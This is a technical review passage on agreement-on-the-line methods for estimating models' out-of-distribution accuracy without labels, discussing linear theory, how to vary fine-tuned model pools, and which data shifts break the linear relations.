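- **The variation in the data has to be spread over many directions.** The eigenvalues of Σ, which measure the variance along its main directions, must not decay too fast from the largest to the smallest.

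How accurate the best classifier must be depends on the shift. Baek and colleagues' simple formula implies an ideal accuracy of 98.2% for m = 0.9 and 99.7% for m = 0.4. These figures are as rough as the formula, and they are targets rather than minimums. For two mixtures with 84% accuracy and m = 0.5, direct calculation gives a required accuracy between about 95% and 99%. Above that range, the mixtures have too little in common, and their agreement falls below the line.

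The condition on the eigenvalues comes from the term ε₁·ε₂, which is small only when there are many dimensions. With ten features it is typically about 0.33, so the similarity scores of pairs with 84% accuracy would typically differ from their average of 0.25 by 0.25. Many of these pairs would be outside the range for a shift of m = 0.5. The agreement points would then scatter, even though the accuracy points would stay exactly on their line.

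A dataset can have many features and still behave as if it had few. In one simulation, Baek and colleagues used 500 features with eigenvalues proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so the first direction has 61% of the variance and the first three have 83%. A classifier's scores depend mostly on how it weights those few directions, and two random sets of so few weights can easily be similar or opposed. The similarity scores varied widely for both mixtures and trained classifiers. The researchers later found a similar difference in eigenvalues between real shifts with tight agreement lines and those with loose ones.

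All of this assumes that accuracy is already on a line. When a shift breaks the accuracy line, a separate theorem in the paper gives a lower bound on how far agreement deviates from the line.

### Parallel lines in regression

Two years earlier, Lee and colleagues had studied models that predict a number instead of a class. For these models, error is the mean squared difference between a model's predictions and the true values, disagreement is the mean squared difference between two models' predictions, and neither is probit-transformed.

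The random-features models compute N features with fixed random weights. Ridge regression, a form of least squares with a penalty on large weights, then trains only the layer on top, using n examples. The inputs are normally distributed, and the shift changes their covariance. The results hold in the limit where N, n and the number of input variables all grow in proportion.

*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) had already proved that, as N varies, the OOD error of such models is an exact linear function of their ID error. The proof requires that the models have more features than training examples and that the ridge penalty shrinks to zero. Lee and colleagues showed that disagreement can also follow a line with the same slope, depending on what the two models share.

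| What the two models share | No ridge penalty | Some ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Exact line | Approximate line |
| Training examples | Exact line through zero | Approximate line |
| Random features | No line | No line |

The entries are for models with more features than examples. With fewer features, there is no line in any of these cases.

The formulas show where the line comes from. When two models share nothing or only their training examples, and there is no penalty, disagreement on either dataset has the form

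disagreement = A × n/(N − n) + B.

A and B differ between ID and OOD data but do not depend on N. As the models get wider, ID and OOD disagreement change only through n/(N − n), so OOD disagreement is a linear function of ID disagreement. The slope is the OOD value of A divided by its ID value. When the models share their random features but have different training examples, a second term varies with N in a different way, and the points follow a curve.

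The error line has the same slope as the disagreement line, but its intercept can be different. As two models trained on the same examples get wider, their disagreement tends to zero, because the random features stop mattering and the data alone determine the predictions. Their error does not tend to zero, since noise and a lack of data affect both models in the same way. Disagreement doesn't measure this shared error, so it can't be used to estimate how the shift changes it. An estimator that used the disagreement line for error would correctly predict how much OOD error changes from one model to another, but could get its level wrong.

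With a ridge penalty, the relation holds only approximately, and the bound on the deviation grows with the penalty. For models trained on the same examples, the bound shrinks to zero as the models get wider.

Lee and colleagues tested the theory on altered CIFAR-10 images, altered images from a small version of ImageNet, and the tissue patches. They trained models with 3,000 to 49,000 random features on 1,000 examples. Disagreement between models trained on the same examples followed a line on all three datasets, although real images are not normally distributed. Error showed no clear linear trend on the ImageNet images or the tissue patches. The researchers think this is because the relation between inputs and labels had also changed, which affects error but not disagreement. A tight disagreement line can therefore appear without an error line, at least for these models.

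It is unclear how much of this carries over to classification. LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022) concluded in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* that accuracy lines in classification and error lines in regression have different causes. In their theory, a classification line comes from a change in the scale of the features, as in the model of Miller and colleagues, while a regression line comes from a change in the subspace, the directions in which the features vary.

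One of their cases takes only two formulas. Suppose the correct weights are β, the training data vary in every direction that matters to β, and a ridge penalty shrinks the learned weights to kβ, with k between 0 and 1. Then

ID error = (1 − k)² × ‖β‖² + ID noise,

OOD error = (1 − k)² × ‖part of β in the OOD subspace‖² + OOD noise.

Changing the penalty changes only (1 − k)², so the points form a line. Its slope is the fraction of ‖β‖² that lies in the OOD subspace. This result doesn't require a normal distribution or the probit transform.

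### Accuracy lines without normal distributions

Other explanations of the accuracy line make no assumption about the shape of the data. In a simple illustration from *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), both test sets contain easy and hard images in different proportions. If classifiers' accuracy on the hard images is a linear function of their accuracy on the easy ones, their overall accuracies on the two sets are also linearly related.

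The same reasoning also applies to disagreement. If errors and disagreements are both five times as common on hard images as on easy ones, moving from 20% hard images to 50% multiplies both rates by 1.67, and the lines match. But this explanation assumes that the two rates rise by the same factor on hard images, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) started from the similarity of real models. They assumed that a more accurate model correctly classifies nearly every input that a less accurate one does. They define the dominance probability as the probability that only the less accurate model classifies an input correctly.

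If three models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each correctly classifies every input that a weaker one does, then the middle model gets an additional group of inputs right compared with the weakest, and the best model gets another group right compared with the middle one. Each group makes up 10% of the ID data. OOD accuracy rises from one model to the next by the corresponding group's share of the OOD data. If the shift makes both groups 20% more common, the three models' accuracies lie on a line with a slope of 1.2. If it changes the groups' frequencies by different factors, they don't lie on a straight line. The accuracies are therefore close to a line if the models are nearly ordered in this way and the shift changes the frequencies of such groups by similar factors.

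Mania and Sra checked both conditions for 66 ImageNet models, with ImageNet-V2 as the OOD data. The dominance probability was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three quarters of them. The shift multiplied the frequencies of the relevant groups by factors between 0.69 and 1.38, with an error of less than one percentage point.

With these limits and perfectly ordered models, the OOD accuracy of the 70% model can be at most 5.5 points from the line through the other two. With a dominance probability of up to 5%, the limit is 8.4 points. If the models made their errors independently, the distance could be 16 points or more. These are worst cases, and the real models were much closer to a line. The largest deviation was 4.4 points with plain percentages and 0.01 (less than half a percentage point) after the probit transform.

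The probit transform may not be essential to this result. Mania and Sra found that a line with one bend, fitted to the untransformed percentages, had an R² of 0.997, compared with 0.998 for a straight line after the transform. They suggest that the good probit fit may be a fortunate coincidence.

Their assumption helps explain the accuracy line but makes the agreement line harder to explain. With two classes and perfectly ordered models, agreement is 100% minus the difference in accuracy. Suppose two models have ID accuracies of 90% and 80%, and OOD accuracies of 80% and 66%. If they are ordered on both datasets, they agree on 90% of the ID inputs and 86% of the OOD inputs. But on the accuracy line, 90% ID corresponds to 80% OOD, so their OOD agreement is six points above the line.

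In the 2025 theory, by contrast, the accuracy line under a scale shift doesn't require models to be similar, and too much similarity moves agreement off that line. The two accounts are compatible if real models are similar enough to be roughly ordered but different enough for agreement to stay on the accuracy line. Neither theory shows that real models must meet both conditions. Mania and Sra left open whether models are similar because of the training data, the type of model or something else.

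### What the theory leaves open for deep networks

The 2025 theory covers linear classifiers that all use the same features. A deep network also ends in a linear classifier, but it learns its own features, and networks with different architectures learn different ones. LeJeune and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold for a fixed set of features, though they may apply to models of the same family whose features are similar. The similarity score compares two sets of weights under one covariance matrix, so it has no direct meaning for networks with different features. In the 2022 study, however, pairs with different architectures were on the same line as the other pairs.

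Checkpoints from a single training run are an even clearer exception. In the mixture model, they would share a random direction because they started from the same weights. With a best classifier at 97.7%, checkpoints with ID accuracies of 84% and 93% would have a similarity score of about 0.95. At m = 0.5, they would agree on about 89% of the OOD inputs, while the line gives 74%. For real checkpoints of an 18-layer network, the agreement and accuracy lines did match, so something in deep training that the theory doesn't identify must make checkpoints differ by more than a straight path from one starting point would allow.

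Random starting weights are also only one source of variety among networks. Baek and colleagues link their requirement of low similarity to earlier findings that deep networks make largely uncorrelated mistakes. This supports the explanation, but it is again an observation that the theory does not derive. We would need a theory of how networks learn features to show that the usual training methods produce similarity scores in the matching range. The formulas for accuracy and agreement also cover only two classes, while most of the benchmarks have ten or more.

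No one has fully explained why the agreement and accuracy lines sometimes differ. Baek and colleagues left open why the slopes and intercepts often differ when the correlation is weak. On CIFAR-10.2 they differ even though the points lie very close to both lines. The linear theory suggests a possible cause. In high dimensions, similarity scores vary little among pairs of models with the same accuracies, so the agreement points can form a narrow band even if all the scores are somewhat too high. The band would then lie above the accuracy line, as it does on CIFAR-10.2, but no one has tested whether this is the cause there.

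## How different must the compared models be from one another?

If a shift makes two models less accurate but they mostly make the same mistakes, their agreement hardly falls, and the agreement line lies above the accuracy line. In the linear theory, the similarity score measures this overlap in mistakes. In practice, a user can control the overlap only indirectly, by choosing which models to include in the pool and how to train them.

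Suppose two ten-class classifiers are each right on 90% of the ID inputs and agree on 88% of them. On the OOD data, each is right 75% of the time. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer half the time. The next table shows how the overlap between their OOD errors affects the estimate. The estimate comes from a line through this pair's agreement point and the chance point, which is at 10% on both axes.

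| OOD inputs that both get wrong | OOD agreement | Estimated OOD accuracy (true value 75%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (independent errors) | 59% | 62% |
| 15% | 73% | 75% |
| 20% | 80% | 82% |
| 25% (errors always on the same inputs) | 88% | 90% |

The estimate is right when 60% of each model's errors are on inputs that the other model also gets wrong, so the models don't have to make unrelated mistakes. If the models are too different, the estimate is too low.

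### Varying models that share a base

The networks in the 2022 study mostly had long training runs, often from random starting weights. Many developers now take a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on broad data, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own task. Models fine-tuned from the same base start with the same weights, and fine-tuning changes those weights only slightly. On unfamiliar inputs, the models might all behave like the base model and make the same mistakes.

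In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena and colleagues tested three ways of making such models differ:

- **Random heads.** Each model gets different starting weights in its last layer, the head, which turns the network's features into class scores.
- **Data order.** Each model sees the same training examples in a different order.
- **Data subsets.** Each model trains on a different random sample of the training data, 10% in the main experiments.

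They varied one of these at a time. They also stopped training at different points, because models with nearly equal in-distribution accuracies would cluster too tightly for a useful linear fit.

For images, the base was a version of CLIP trained on about two billion captioned pictures. Most of the image experiments used linear probes, which leave the base unchanged and train only a linear classifier on its features. For language, the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of three fairly small models, GPT-2 Medium, OPT-125M and BERT. One language task was the reading comprehension test described earlier, with Wikipedia passages as ID data and Amazon reviews or Reddit posts as OOD data. The other was deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with MNLI as ID data and SNLI as OOD data.

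The next table gives the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average error as a percentage of the true value, for ALine's estimates.

| Base and training | OOD data | Random heads | Data order | Data subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, linear probes | Altered CIFAR-10 | 14.64 | 37.01 | 35.85 |
| CLIP, all weights | Altered CIFAR-10 | 29.37 | 69.98 | 33.57 |
| GPT-2, all weights | Amazon reviews | 6.34 | 10.30 | 16.21 |
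| GPT-2, all weights | Reddit posts | 3.48 | 9.59 | 13.94 |
| OPT, all weights | Amazon reviews | 6.54 | 11.37 | 11.15 |
| OPT, all weights | Reddit posts | 5.43 | 8.70 | 9.65 |
| BERT, all weights | Amazon reviews | 14.70 | 16.55 | 22.13 |
| BERT, all weights | Reddit posts | 8.62 | 9.16 | 18.64 |
| OPT, all weights | SNLI | 11.70 | 15.40 | 15.50 |
| OPT, linear probes | SNLI | 5.4 | 12.4 | 8.6 |
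| GPT-2, linear probes | SNLI | 5.9 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

Random heads gave the lowest error in every row except the last, where subsets did slightly better. The advantage of random heads was small in some rows, such as BERT on Reddit posts, and very large in others. On OfficeHome, a set of images of 65 everyday objects in four styles, the researchers trained CLIP probes on one style and tested them on the other three. The error was between 10% and 14% for random heads and between 21% and 110% for data order. For subsets it was between 78% and 121% in three of the four cases and 3,078% in the fourth, though that published figure probably lacks a decimal point.

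The 14.64% error for random heads on altered CIFAR-10 images is an average over all 19 alterations, including a few with loose agreement lines that a user would discard. On the remaining alterations, ALine-D's error was 5.4%.

### A tight line with the wrong slope

With CLIP probes, all three kinds of pool had strong linear relations in both accuracy and agreement, so scattered agreement points do not explain why the pools with the same starting head failed. Only the data order or subset varied in those pools, and their agreement lines were too steep, running close to the diagonal where ID and OOD rates are equal. The models were less accurate on the OOD data but agreed almost as often as on the ID data, so ALine overestimated their OOD accuracy. For example, a 37% overestimate would turn a true OOD accuracy of 60% into an estimate of 82%.

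When every pair of models is too similar, the R² check has a serious problem because the points can still form a tight line, as in the linear theory. For example, a user who fine-tunes a dozen models from one base, changing only the order of the data, can get an almost perfect agreement line and a badly wrong estimate.

Comparing different kinds of pool would be a better check. In one set of experiments on CLIP features, Saxena and colleagues found that models from all three kinds of pool were on the same accuracy line, but only the random-head pool had an agreement line that matched it. A user can see without OOD labels when two pools have different agreement lines. If the models in both pools are expected to share an accuracy line, at least one agreement line must be wrong. In these experiments, the steeper ones were wrong. If the agreement lines are identical, both could still be wrong.

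The researchers repeated the comparison with other learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples processed in each training step). They also tried three methods that adapt GPT-2 by training only a small set of weights. In each case, random heads were the only one of the three sources of variety that gave matching lines. A shortage of training data can't explain the failures, because the data-order models trained on as many examples as the random-head models.

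### Why the starting head might matter

Saxena and colleagues did not explain why random heads work best, but the way a linear probe learns suggests a reason. Let f(x) be the list of features that the base model computes for input x, and let p_k(x) be the probe's probability for class k. With the usual training loss, each step changes the weights for class k as follows:

new weights = old weights − step size × average of [p_k(x) − y_k] × f(x),

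where y_k is 1 if k is the true class and 0 otherwise. The average is over the training examples in that step. Every change to the head is thus a weighted sum of training features. If the training features are close to zero in some direction, the head's weights in that direction barely change, and most of the random start survives there.

These leftover weights have little effect on ID inputs, whose features are also close to zero in that direction. A shift may make the features much larger in that direction. The leftover weights then add different random amounts to the scores of probes with different starting heads, so their predictions diverge. Probes with the same starting head have the same amounts added, which pushes them towards the same mistakes.

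This would also explain why training the probes on different subsets is not enough. These probes can disagree on ID inputs because they learned from different examples, but they still share the leftover part of the starting head, so their disagreement may not grow enough when the data shift. This fits the 2025 theory of Baek and colleagues, in which classifiers that share a random direction are too similar for their agreement to stay on the accuracy line.

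CLIP probes trained on different subsets share their features but differ in their training data. In the random-features theory of Lee and colleagues, regression models of this kind have no disagreement line. The probes' agreement did follow a line, but with the wrong slope. The two results are compatible because the regression models are solved exactly and do not depend on an initial head, whereas the probes start from one and stop training early.

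An agreement line depends on how much agreement changes between the ID and OOD data. A pool can have plenty of variety on the ID data and still gain too little variety on the OOD data. Earlier work on ID data might still have led a user to choose subsets, since Jiang and colleagues had found that networks trained on separate data agreed less than networks that differed only in their starting weights.

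### When the source of variety matters less

When models are trained heavily from scratch, the source of variety among them seems not to matter. Saxena and colleagues trained 18-layer networks this way on CIFAR-10, for up to 200 passes through the data, and tested them on images with simulated snow. The agreement line matched the accuracy line whichever source they varied. Long training at a high learning rate moves the weights far from their starting values, so changing only the data order can produce quite different networks. This fits the 2022 finding that checkpoints from a single run can be enough.

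The researchers suggest that the source of variety matters less as training changes more of the base model. Their language results partly support this, since the three sources differed less there than for CLIP probes. But more training did not reliably improve the match, since fine-tuning all of CLIP's weights roughly doubled the errors for random heads and data order while slightly reducing the error for subsets.

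Generating text was another exception. In the reading comprehension experiments above, models picked out a span of the passage, which requires a new head. The researchers also trained GPT-2 to write its answers word by word. This requires no new head, so they randomised the starting values of small matrices added for fine-tuning instead. All three sources of variety gave matching lines, with errors on Reddit posts of 6.6% for random starting values, 6.6% for data order and 10.1% for subsets. On Amazon reviews, the errors were 13.9%, 12.1% and 16.4%. The researchers think that choosing each word from the whole vocabulary already creates enough variety.

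Baek and colleagues asked in 2022 whether a pool should also mix architectures. For CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10 with fog, they compared pools of 20 networks that shared an 18-layer architecture to pools of 20 networks of various kinds. For the satellite images, each pool had ten networks. They drew each kind of pool ten times at random and averaged ALine-D's errors. The average error was lower for the mixed pools on both CIFAR-10 shifts, but higher on the satellite images.

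The satellite result may depend on the particular networks tested, even though it was repeated over ten random draws. The collection contained only 11 networks of the architecture in question, and each draw included all but one of them, so the draws were nearly identical.

A narrow range of architectures can be enough. In the 2022 study, ALine-D had its lowest error on the cell images, where the pool contained 36 networks with only three architectures. The networks also differed in other ways, including optimisation method and regularisation strength. Mixing architectures is a reasonable default when suitable networks already exist, but the evidence does not show that it is necessary.

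### What linear probes change about the original claim

The 2022 study concluded that matching lines were special to neural networks, partly because linear classifiers on raw pixels did not have them. But linear probes on CLIP features are also linear classifiers, and they do have matching lines when their heads are random, so linearity does not prevent the match.

The probes also show that using a neural network is not enough to make the lines match. All the CLIP probes computed their features with the same network, but only the pools with random heads had matching lines. Whether the lines match depends on how the models' predictions vary, which depends on the features, the starting weights and the amount of training.

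Models can be varied enough even when the task has little training data. Saxena and colleagues trained probes with random heads on just ten CIFAR-10 images per class and again found matching lines.

The 2025 simulations by Baek and colleagues gave matching lines without a neural network, which counts against the argument that a network is essential because it produced the features. Neural networks trained in the usual way may just be the most common models with the right amount of variety.

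### Pools from several base models

A user may already have models that other people fine-tuned from different bases for the same task. The different bases provide variety but bring two new risks. First, the models' accuracies may not fall on a single line, as sometimes happens with pretrained image models. Second, models from different bases may agree too little, or some pairs may agree much more than others because their bases learned from similar data. The agreement points could then scatter even if the accuracies fall on a line.

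Saxena and colleagues tested this with 11 language models:

- OPT with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights);
- GPT-2 in four sizes;
- a small GPT-Neo model;
- Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and Alpaca and Vicuna, two models of the same size that the paper describes as versions of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions.

After fine-tuning on the same task, all 11 models fell on the same accuracy line. Pairs with different base models fell on the same agreement line as pairs that shared one, and that line closely matched the accuracy line. This held for reading comprehension and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers suspect that the accuracies followed one line because the models' pretraining texts were fairly similar. The result may not extend to models with very different pretraining data, and the models tested come from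 only four families.

The next table gives the errors of ALine and three other methods as a percentage of the true value. The language pools combined several base models with random heads, while the image pools contained only linear probes on CLIP features. The table omits shifts where the agreement line had an R² of 0.95 or less.

| OOD data | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | Difference of confidences | Naive agreement |
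|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered CIFAR-10 | 5.44 | 4.73 | 6.90 | 11.91 | 17.39 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.95 | 1.99 | 2.60 | 5.36 | 16.95 |
| Altered CIFAR-100 | 7.17 | 6.79 | 8.18 | 14.96 | 17.66 |
| Altered ImageNet | 15.03 | 14.17 | 15.90 | 13.42 | 32.27 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 8.44 | 8.43 | 3.02 | 8.43 | 22.21 |
| Satellite images | 14.26 | 7.29 | 12.17 | 8.76 | 141.31 |
| OfficeHome (average of four styles) | 14.78 | 11.90 | 46.06 | 44.37 | 37.53 |
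| SQuAD-Shifts, Amazon reviews | 3.61 | 4.93 | 24.35 | 7.31 | 26.46 |
| SQuAD-Shifts, Reddit posts | 3.61 | 3.48 | 19.06 | 9.18 | 26.56 |
| SQuAD-Shifts, New York Times | 1.64 | 1.75 | 4.01 | 2.80 | 23.46 |
| SQuAD-Shifts, new Wikipedia passages | 6.33 | 6.58 | 5.18 | 7.50 | 25.24 |
| MNLI, mismatched part | 0.55 | 0.41 | 12.00 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| SNLI | 2.90 | 2.10 | 6.30 | 8.40 | 2.50 |

One of the two ALine estimators had the lowest error on all but three of these shifts. ATC was clearly better on ImageNet-V2, as it had been in the 2022 study with completely different networks. On the reading comprehension task, the correlation with true performance was 0.98 for ALine-D on both Amazon reviews and Reddit posts, compared with 0.64 and 0.79 for projection norm.

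ALine's lead on reading comprehension is probably smaller than it looks in the table. The confidence methods can't easily estimate F1, so the researchers had them estimate exact match instead, while ALine's figures appear to be for F1. Exact match is never higher than F1, so the same absolute error is usually a larger percentage of exact match. ATC's 12% error on the mismatched part of MNLI is also hard to explain, because that shift barely changes accuracy and ATC's threshold is set to reproduce the ID accuracy.

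Naive agreement had an average error of 141% on the satellite images, so pairs of probes agreed roughly 2.4 times as often as they were right. ALine-S still estimated their accuracy with an error of 7.3%.

ALine-S did better than ALine-D on most of these shifts, whereas ALine-D was usually better in the 2022 study. In these pools, a pair's distance from the agreement line may depend more on how similar the two models are than on their accuracy. If so, ALine-D's corrections would add errors.

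### Larger language models

The largest models in these experiments had 7 billion parameters and dated from 2023. Later studies measured how often larger models' errors coincide, but did not test whether agreement follows the accuracy line.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 349 models from one public collection of test results and 71 from another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They trained simple linear classifiers on the models' internal activity to judge whether statements were true. The errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between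 models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families.

These results suggest that models from several developers will vary more than models from a single family, but that even unrelated models will share many errors. Shared errors do not by themselves rule out matching lines. The linear theory requires more accurate classifiers to be more similar, and the networks in the 2022 study shared errors too. To find out whether agreement falls by the right amount, someone would have to compare large models on labeled data, both familiar and shifted.

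## Which changes in the data break the line?

Even with a varied pool of models, the method can fail on some shifts. On some, neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line. On others, accuracy follows a line but agreement is scattered, or both follow a curve. The correlation can even be negative, so that models with better ID accuracy do worse on the new data.

### Shifts with no useful line

On the tissue patches, Baek and colleagues' agreement line gives an OOD accuracy of about 76% for every network with 95% ID accuracy. The true OOD accuracy of these networks ranges from about 50% to 95%, so the estimate can be anywhere from about 26 points too high to 19 points too low.

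Miller and colleagues looked for the cause of the spread in out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Pretraining on ImageNet did not tighten the relation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy. Strong data augmentation, training on randomly altered copies of the images, greatly reduced the spread but did not remove it.

The researchers also suspected that the patches are too alike. Many come from the same slide, so a network that misclassifies one patch will probably misclassify its neighbours. If 10,000 patches carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of four points instead of 0.4. To test this, they built CIFAR-10 sets from a few images and many altered copies of each. Repetition in the test set increased the spread in OOD accuracy much more than repetition in the training set did. This probably explains some of the scatter on the tissue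 patches, but sampling error of a few points can't produce a range from 50% to 95%.

On the wildlife pictures, some of the scatter comes from mixing pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch, which follow a different accuracy line. Among the pretrained networks, the relation also depends on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ImageNet's varied photographs helps networks handle new viewpoints, such as those from cameras in new places. Satellite images are always taken from above, so pretraining would give no such advantage there, and both groups of networks do share a line on those images.

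Fitting a separate line to each group would not be enough for the wildlife networks trained from scratch, because their accuracy line has an R² of only 0.536.

Models that have not been trained on the ID data may follow another relation. When Miller and colleagues had networks trained on ImageNet classify CIFAR-10 pictures without further training, the accuracies formed a separate line closer to the diagonal. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* reports only weak relations, in both F1 and agreement, among checkpoints of the language model OLMo that had not been fine-tuned.

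### Noise that changes the shape of the data

Among the alterations to CIFAR-10 images, Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to each pixel, gives one of the weakest relations between models' accuracy on the original images and their accuracy on the altered ones. Across the same models, Miller and colleagues measured an R² of 0.44 with this noise and 0.93 with noise of similar strength that had the same covariance as the images.

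The two-class model from the theory of scale shifts explains why. For a linear classifier with weights w, independent noise of variance s² changes the covariance of each class from Σ to Σ + s²I, where I is the identity matrix, and multiplies the probit of the classifier's accuracy by

√( w·Σw / (w·Σw + s²‖w‖²) ).

This factor depends on w, so two classifiers with the same ID accuracy can lose different amounts of accuracy. Matched noise, which has covariance cΣ, multiplies every classifier's probit by the same factor, 1/√(1 + c). This is a scale shift, so all the classifiers stay on one line.

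Images vary much more in broad patterns of light and dark than in fine detail. Suppose one classifier relies on a broad pattern and another on a fine detail that varies a fifth as much, and each feature's class means are one of its own standard deviations from zero.

| | Classifier using a broad pattern | Classifier using fine detail |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the feature | 1 | 0.2 |
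| ID accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| OOD accuracy, independent noise (standard deviation 0.5) | 81% | 64% |
| OOD accuracy, matched noise (25% more variance) | 81% | 81% |

Independent noise obscures the fine detail but barely affects the broad pattern. This also helps explain why Miller and colleagues found that a ridge penalty makes linear classifiers more robust to such noise, since the penalty discourages them from relying on features that vary little.

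In the 2022 study, agreement was also closer to a line when the noise was matched. We would expect this from the linear theory, because independent noise changes each pair's similarity score as well as the accuracies.

The shape of the covariance explains only part of the difference. Noise with matched covariance still gave a looser fit than fog, which had an R² of 0.99. Miller and colleagues also found that every alteration gave a more linear accuracy relation on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and they left the reason as an open question.

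### When only agreement scatters

In their 2025 theory paper, Baek and colleagues trained linear probes on CLIP features and tested them on all 19 altered versions of CIFAR-10. On most versions, the accuracy points and the agreement points each fell close to a line. On six, the agreement points were noticeably more scattered than the accuracy points.

| Alteration | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
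|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Shot noise | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Speckle noise | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Glass blur | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Impulse noise | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| JPEG compression | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Fog, contrast and motion blur (each) | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A loose agreement line therefore does not prove that accuracy is off the line. A user who saw an R² of 0.78 for Gaussian noise would be right not to estimate accuracy from that line, but could still choose a good probe by its ID accuracy.

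To find out what the six alterations have in common, the researchers calculated the covariance of the CLIP features within each class and averaged it over the classes. The eigenvalues decayed faster for these six than for the other 13, so more of the variation was in a few directions. In the linear theory, this concentration makes similarity scores vary widely and scatters the agreement points.

However, the alterations with the weakest agreement relations also caused the largest drops in accuracy. Because the theory predicts trouble from both large shifts and fast decay, this experiment can't separate the two. The simulations with fast decay also kept the covariance the same before and after the shift, whereas the CLIP features had different eigenvalues under different alterations. The match with the theory is encouraging, but it comes from one base model and one family of artificial shifts.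 A user without labels also couldn't repeat the calculation exactly, because it groups the images by their true class.

### How large the errors become

In 2022, Baek and colleagues measured the following errors on the tissue patches and the wildlife pictures, in percentage points.

| Method | Tissue patches (MAE) | Wildlife pictures (MAE) |
|---|---|---|
| ALine-D | 5.47 | 4.95 |
| ALine-S | 8.31 | 6.01 |
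| Naive agreement | 6.79 | 7.35 |
| ATC | 11.93 | 12.12 |
| Average confidence | 13.30 | 4.46 |
| Difference of confidences | 13.57 | 5.02 |

ALine-D did better than ATC on both, even though its main assumption did not hold. Baek and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it.

ALine-D's adjustments for individual networks probably helped, since a network that fails on the new hospital's patches will often disagree with those that still work. ALine-S makes no such adjustments, and on the tissue patches it did worse than even naive agreement.

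The 2024 study by Saxena and colleagues suggests the opposite. The next table gives the estimation errors it reports on shifts with loose agreement lines, as percentages of the true accuracy. They are not comparable with the errors above, which are in percentage points.

| OOD data | Agreement R² | ALine-D (MAPE) | ALine-S (MAPE) | Naive agreement (MAPE) | ATC (MAPE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 0.85 | 65.59 | 56.67 | 41.85 | 42.77 |
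| CIFAR-10, glass blur | 0.89 | 44.24 | 44.97 | 31.24 | 33.58 |
| CIFAR-10, shot noise | 0.89 | 45.02 | 37.60 | 27.70 | 28.25 |
| CIFAR-10, speckle noise | 0.90 | 36.67 | 30.13 | 23.45 | 22.72 |
| CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise | 0.93 | 34.98 | 32.21 | 28.88 | 21.18 |
| CIFAR-100, glass blur | 0.93 | 66.03 | 63.45 | 42.41 | 25.47 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise | 0.89 | 50.10 | 47.26 | 73.47 | 13.21 |
| ImageNet, glass blur | 0.87 | 74.20 | 71.84 | 100.32 | 15.97 |
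| ImageNet, impulse noise | 0.88 | 62.86 | 59.68 | 87.83 | 16.54 |
| ImageNet, shot noise | 0.88 | 53.89 | 51.12 | 78.37 | 14.66 |
| Wildlife pictures | 0.85 | 22.05 | 25.29 | 46.42 | 37.25 |
| Tissue patches | 0.59 | 10.14 | 6.44 | 13.26 | 6.46 |

Over the ten altered sets, the average error was 53% for ALine-D and 23% for ATC. Two other confidence-based methods did worse than both, with average errors of 68% for average confidence and 61% for difference of confidences.

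ATC's advantage was largest on ImageNet, where its average error over the four sets was 15%. Its error was about the same on the ImageNet alterations with tight agreement lines, so whatever scattered the agreement points on the four sets did not affect ATC. On CIFAR-10, its error rose from 7% on the tight alterations to 32% on the four in the table. ATC was the better choice on these four sets, but its estimates were still poor.

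Much of the conflict between the two studies disappears when we compare the same shifts. Both found ALine-D better than ATC on the wildlife pictures. On the tissue patches, the 2024 study found almost identical errors for ALine-S and ATC, though ALine-D did worse. ATC won by a large margin only on noise and glass blur, and the 2022 study tested no alterations of this kind.

The change in error measure probably does not explain ATC's better results in 2024, because a percentage error gives more weight to models with low OOD accuracy, on which ATC usually does worst.

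The pools are a more likely explanation. The tissue and wildlife networks of 2022 had learned their own features, whereas all the image models of 2024 were linear probes on the same CLIP features. If noise distorts those features, it can cause all the probes to make the same errors, which keeps their agreement too high. A probe's confidence may still fall, and ATC's estimate would fall with it. Shared features would also explain why ALine-D lost its advantage over ALine-S on the tissue patches, since the probes would be less likely to make different errors. Running both kinds of pool on the same noisy images would test this explanation.

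### Does agreement always scatter when accuracy does?

The R² check is safe only if agreement leaves the line whenever accuracy does. Baek and colleagues proved a partial guarantee in 2025 for the mixtures of a best classifier and a random direction. Suppose that the model farthest from the accuracy line is below it by δ on the probit scale. Write u for the probit of its ID accuracy, u* for that of the best classifier and m for the slope of the accuracy line. The effect of this accuracy error on the agreement of some pair in the pool is then at least

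[2Φ(m√(u*² − u²)) − 1] × δ.

The proof pairs the bad model with the best classifier. Agreement with a nearly perfect classifier is almost the same as accuracy, so most of the bad model's deviation carries over to the pair's agreement. If the two have ID accuracies of 84% and 97.7%, at least 61% of the deviation carries over when the slope is 0.5, and at least 83% when it is 0.8.

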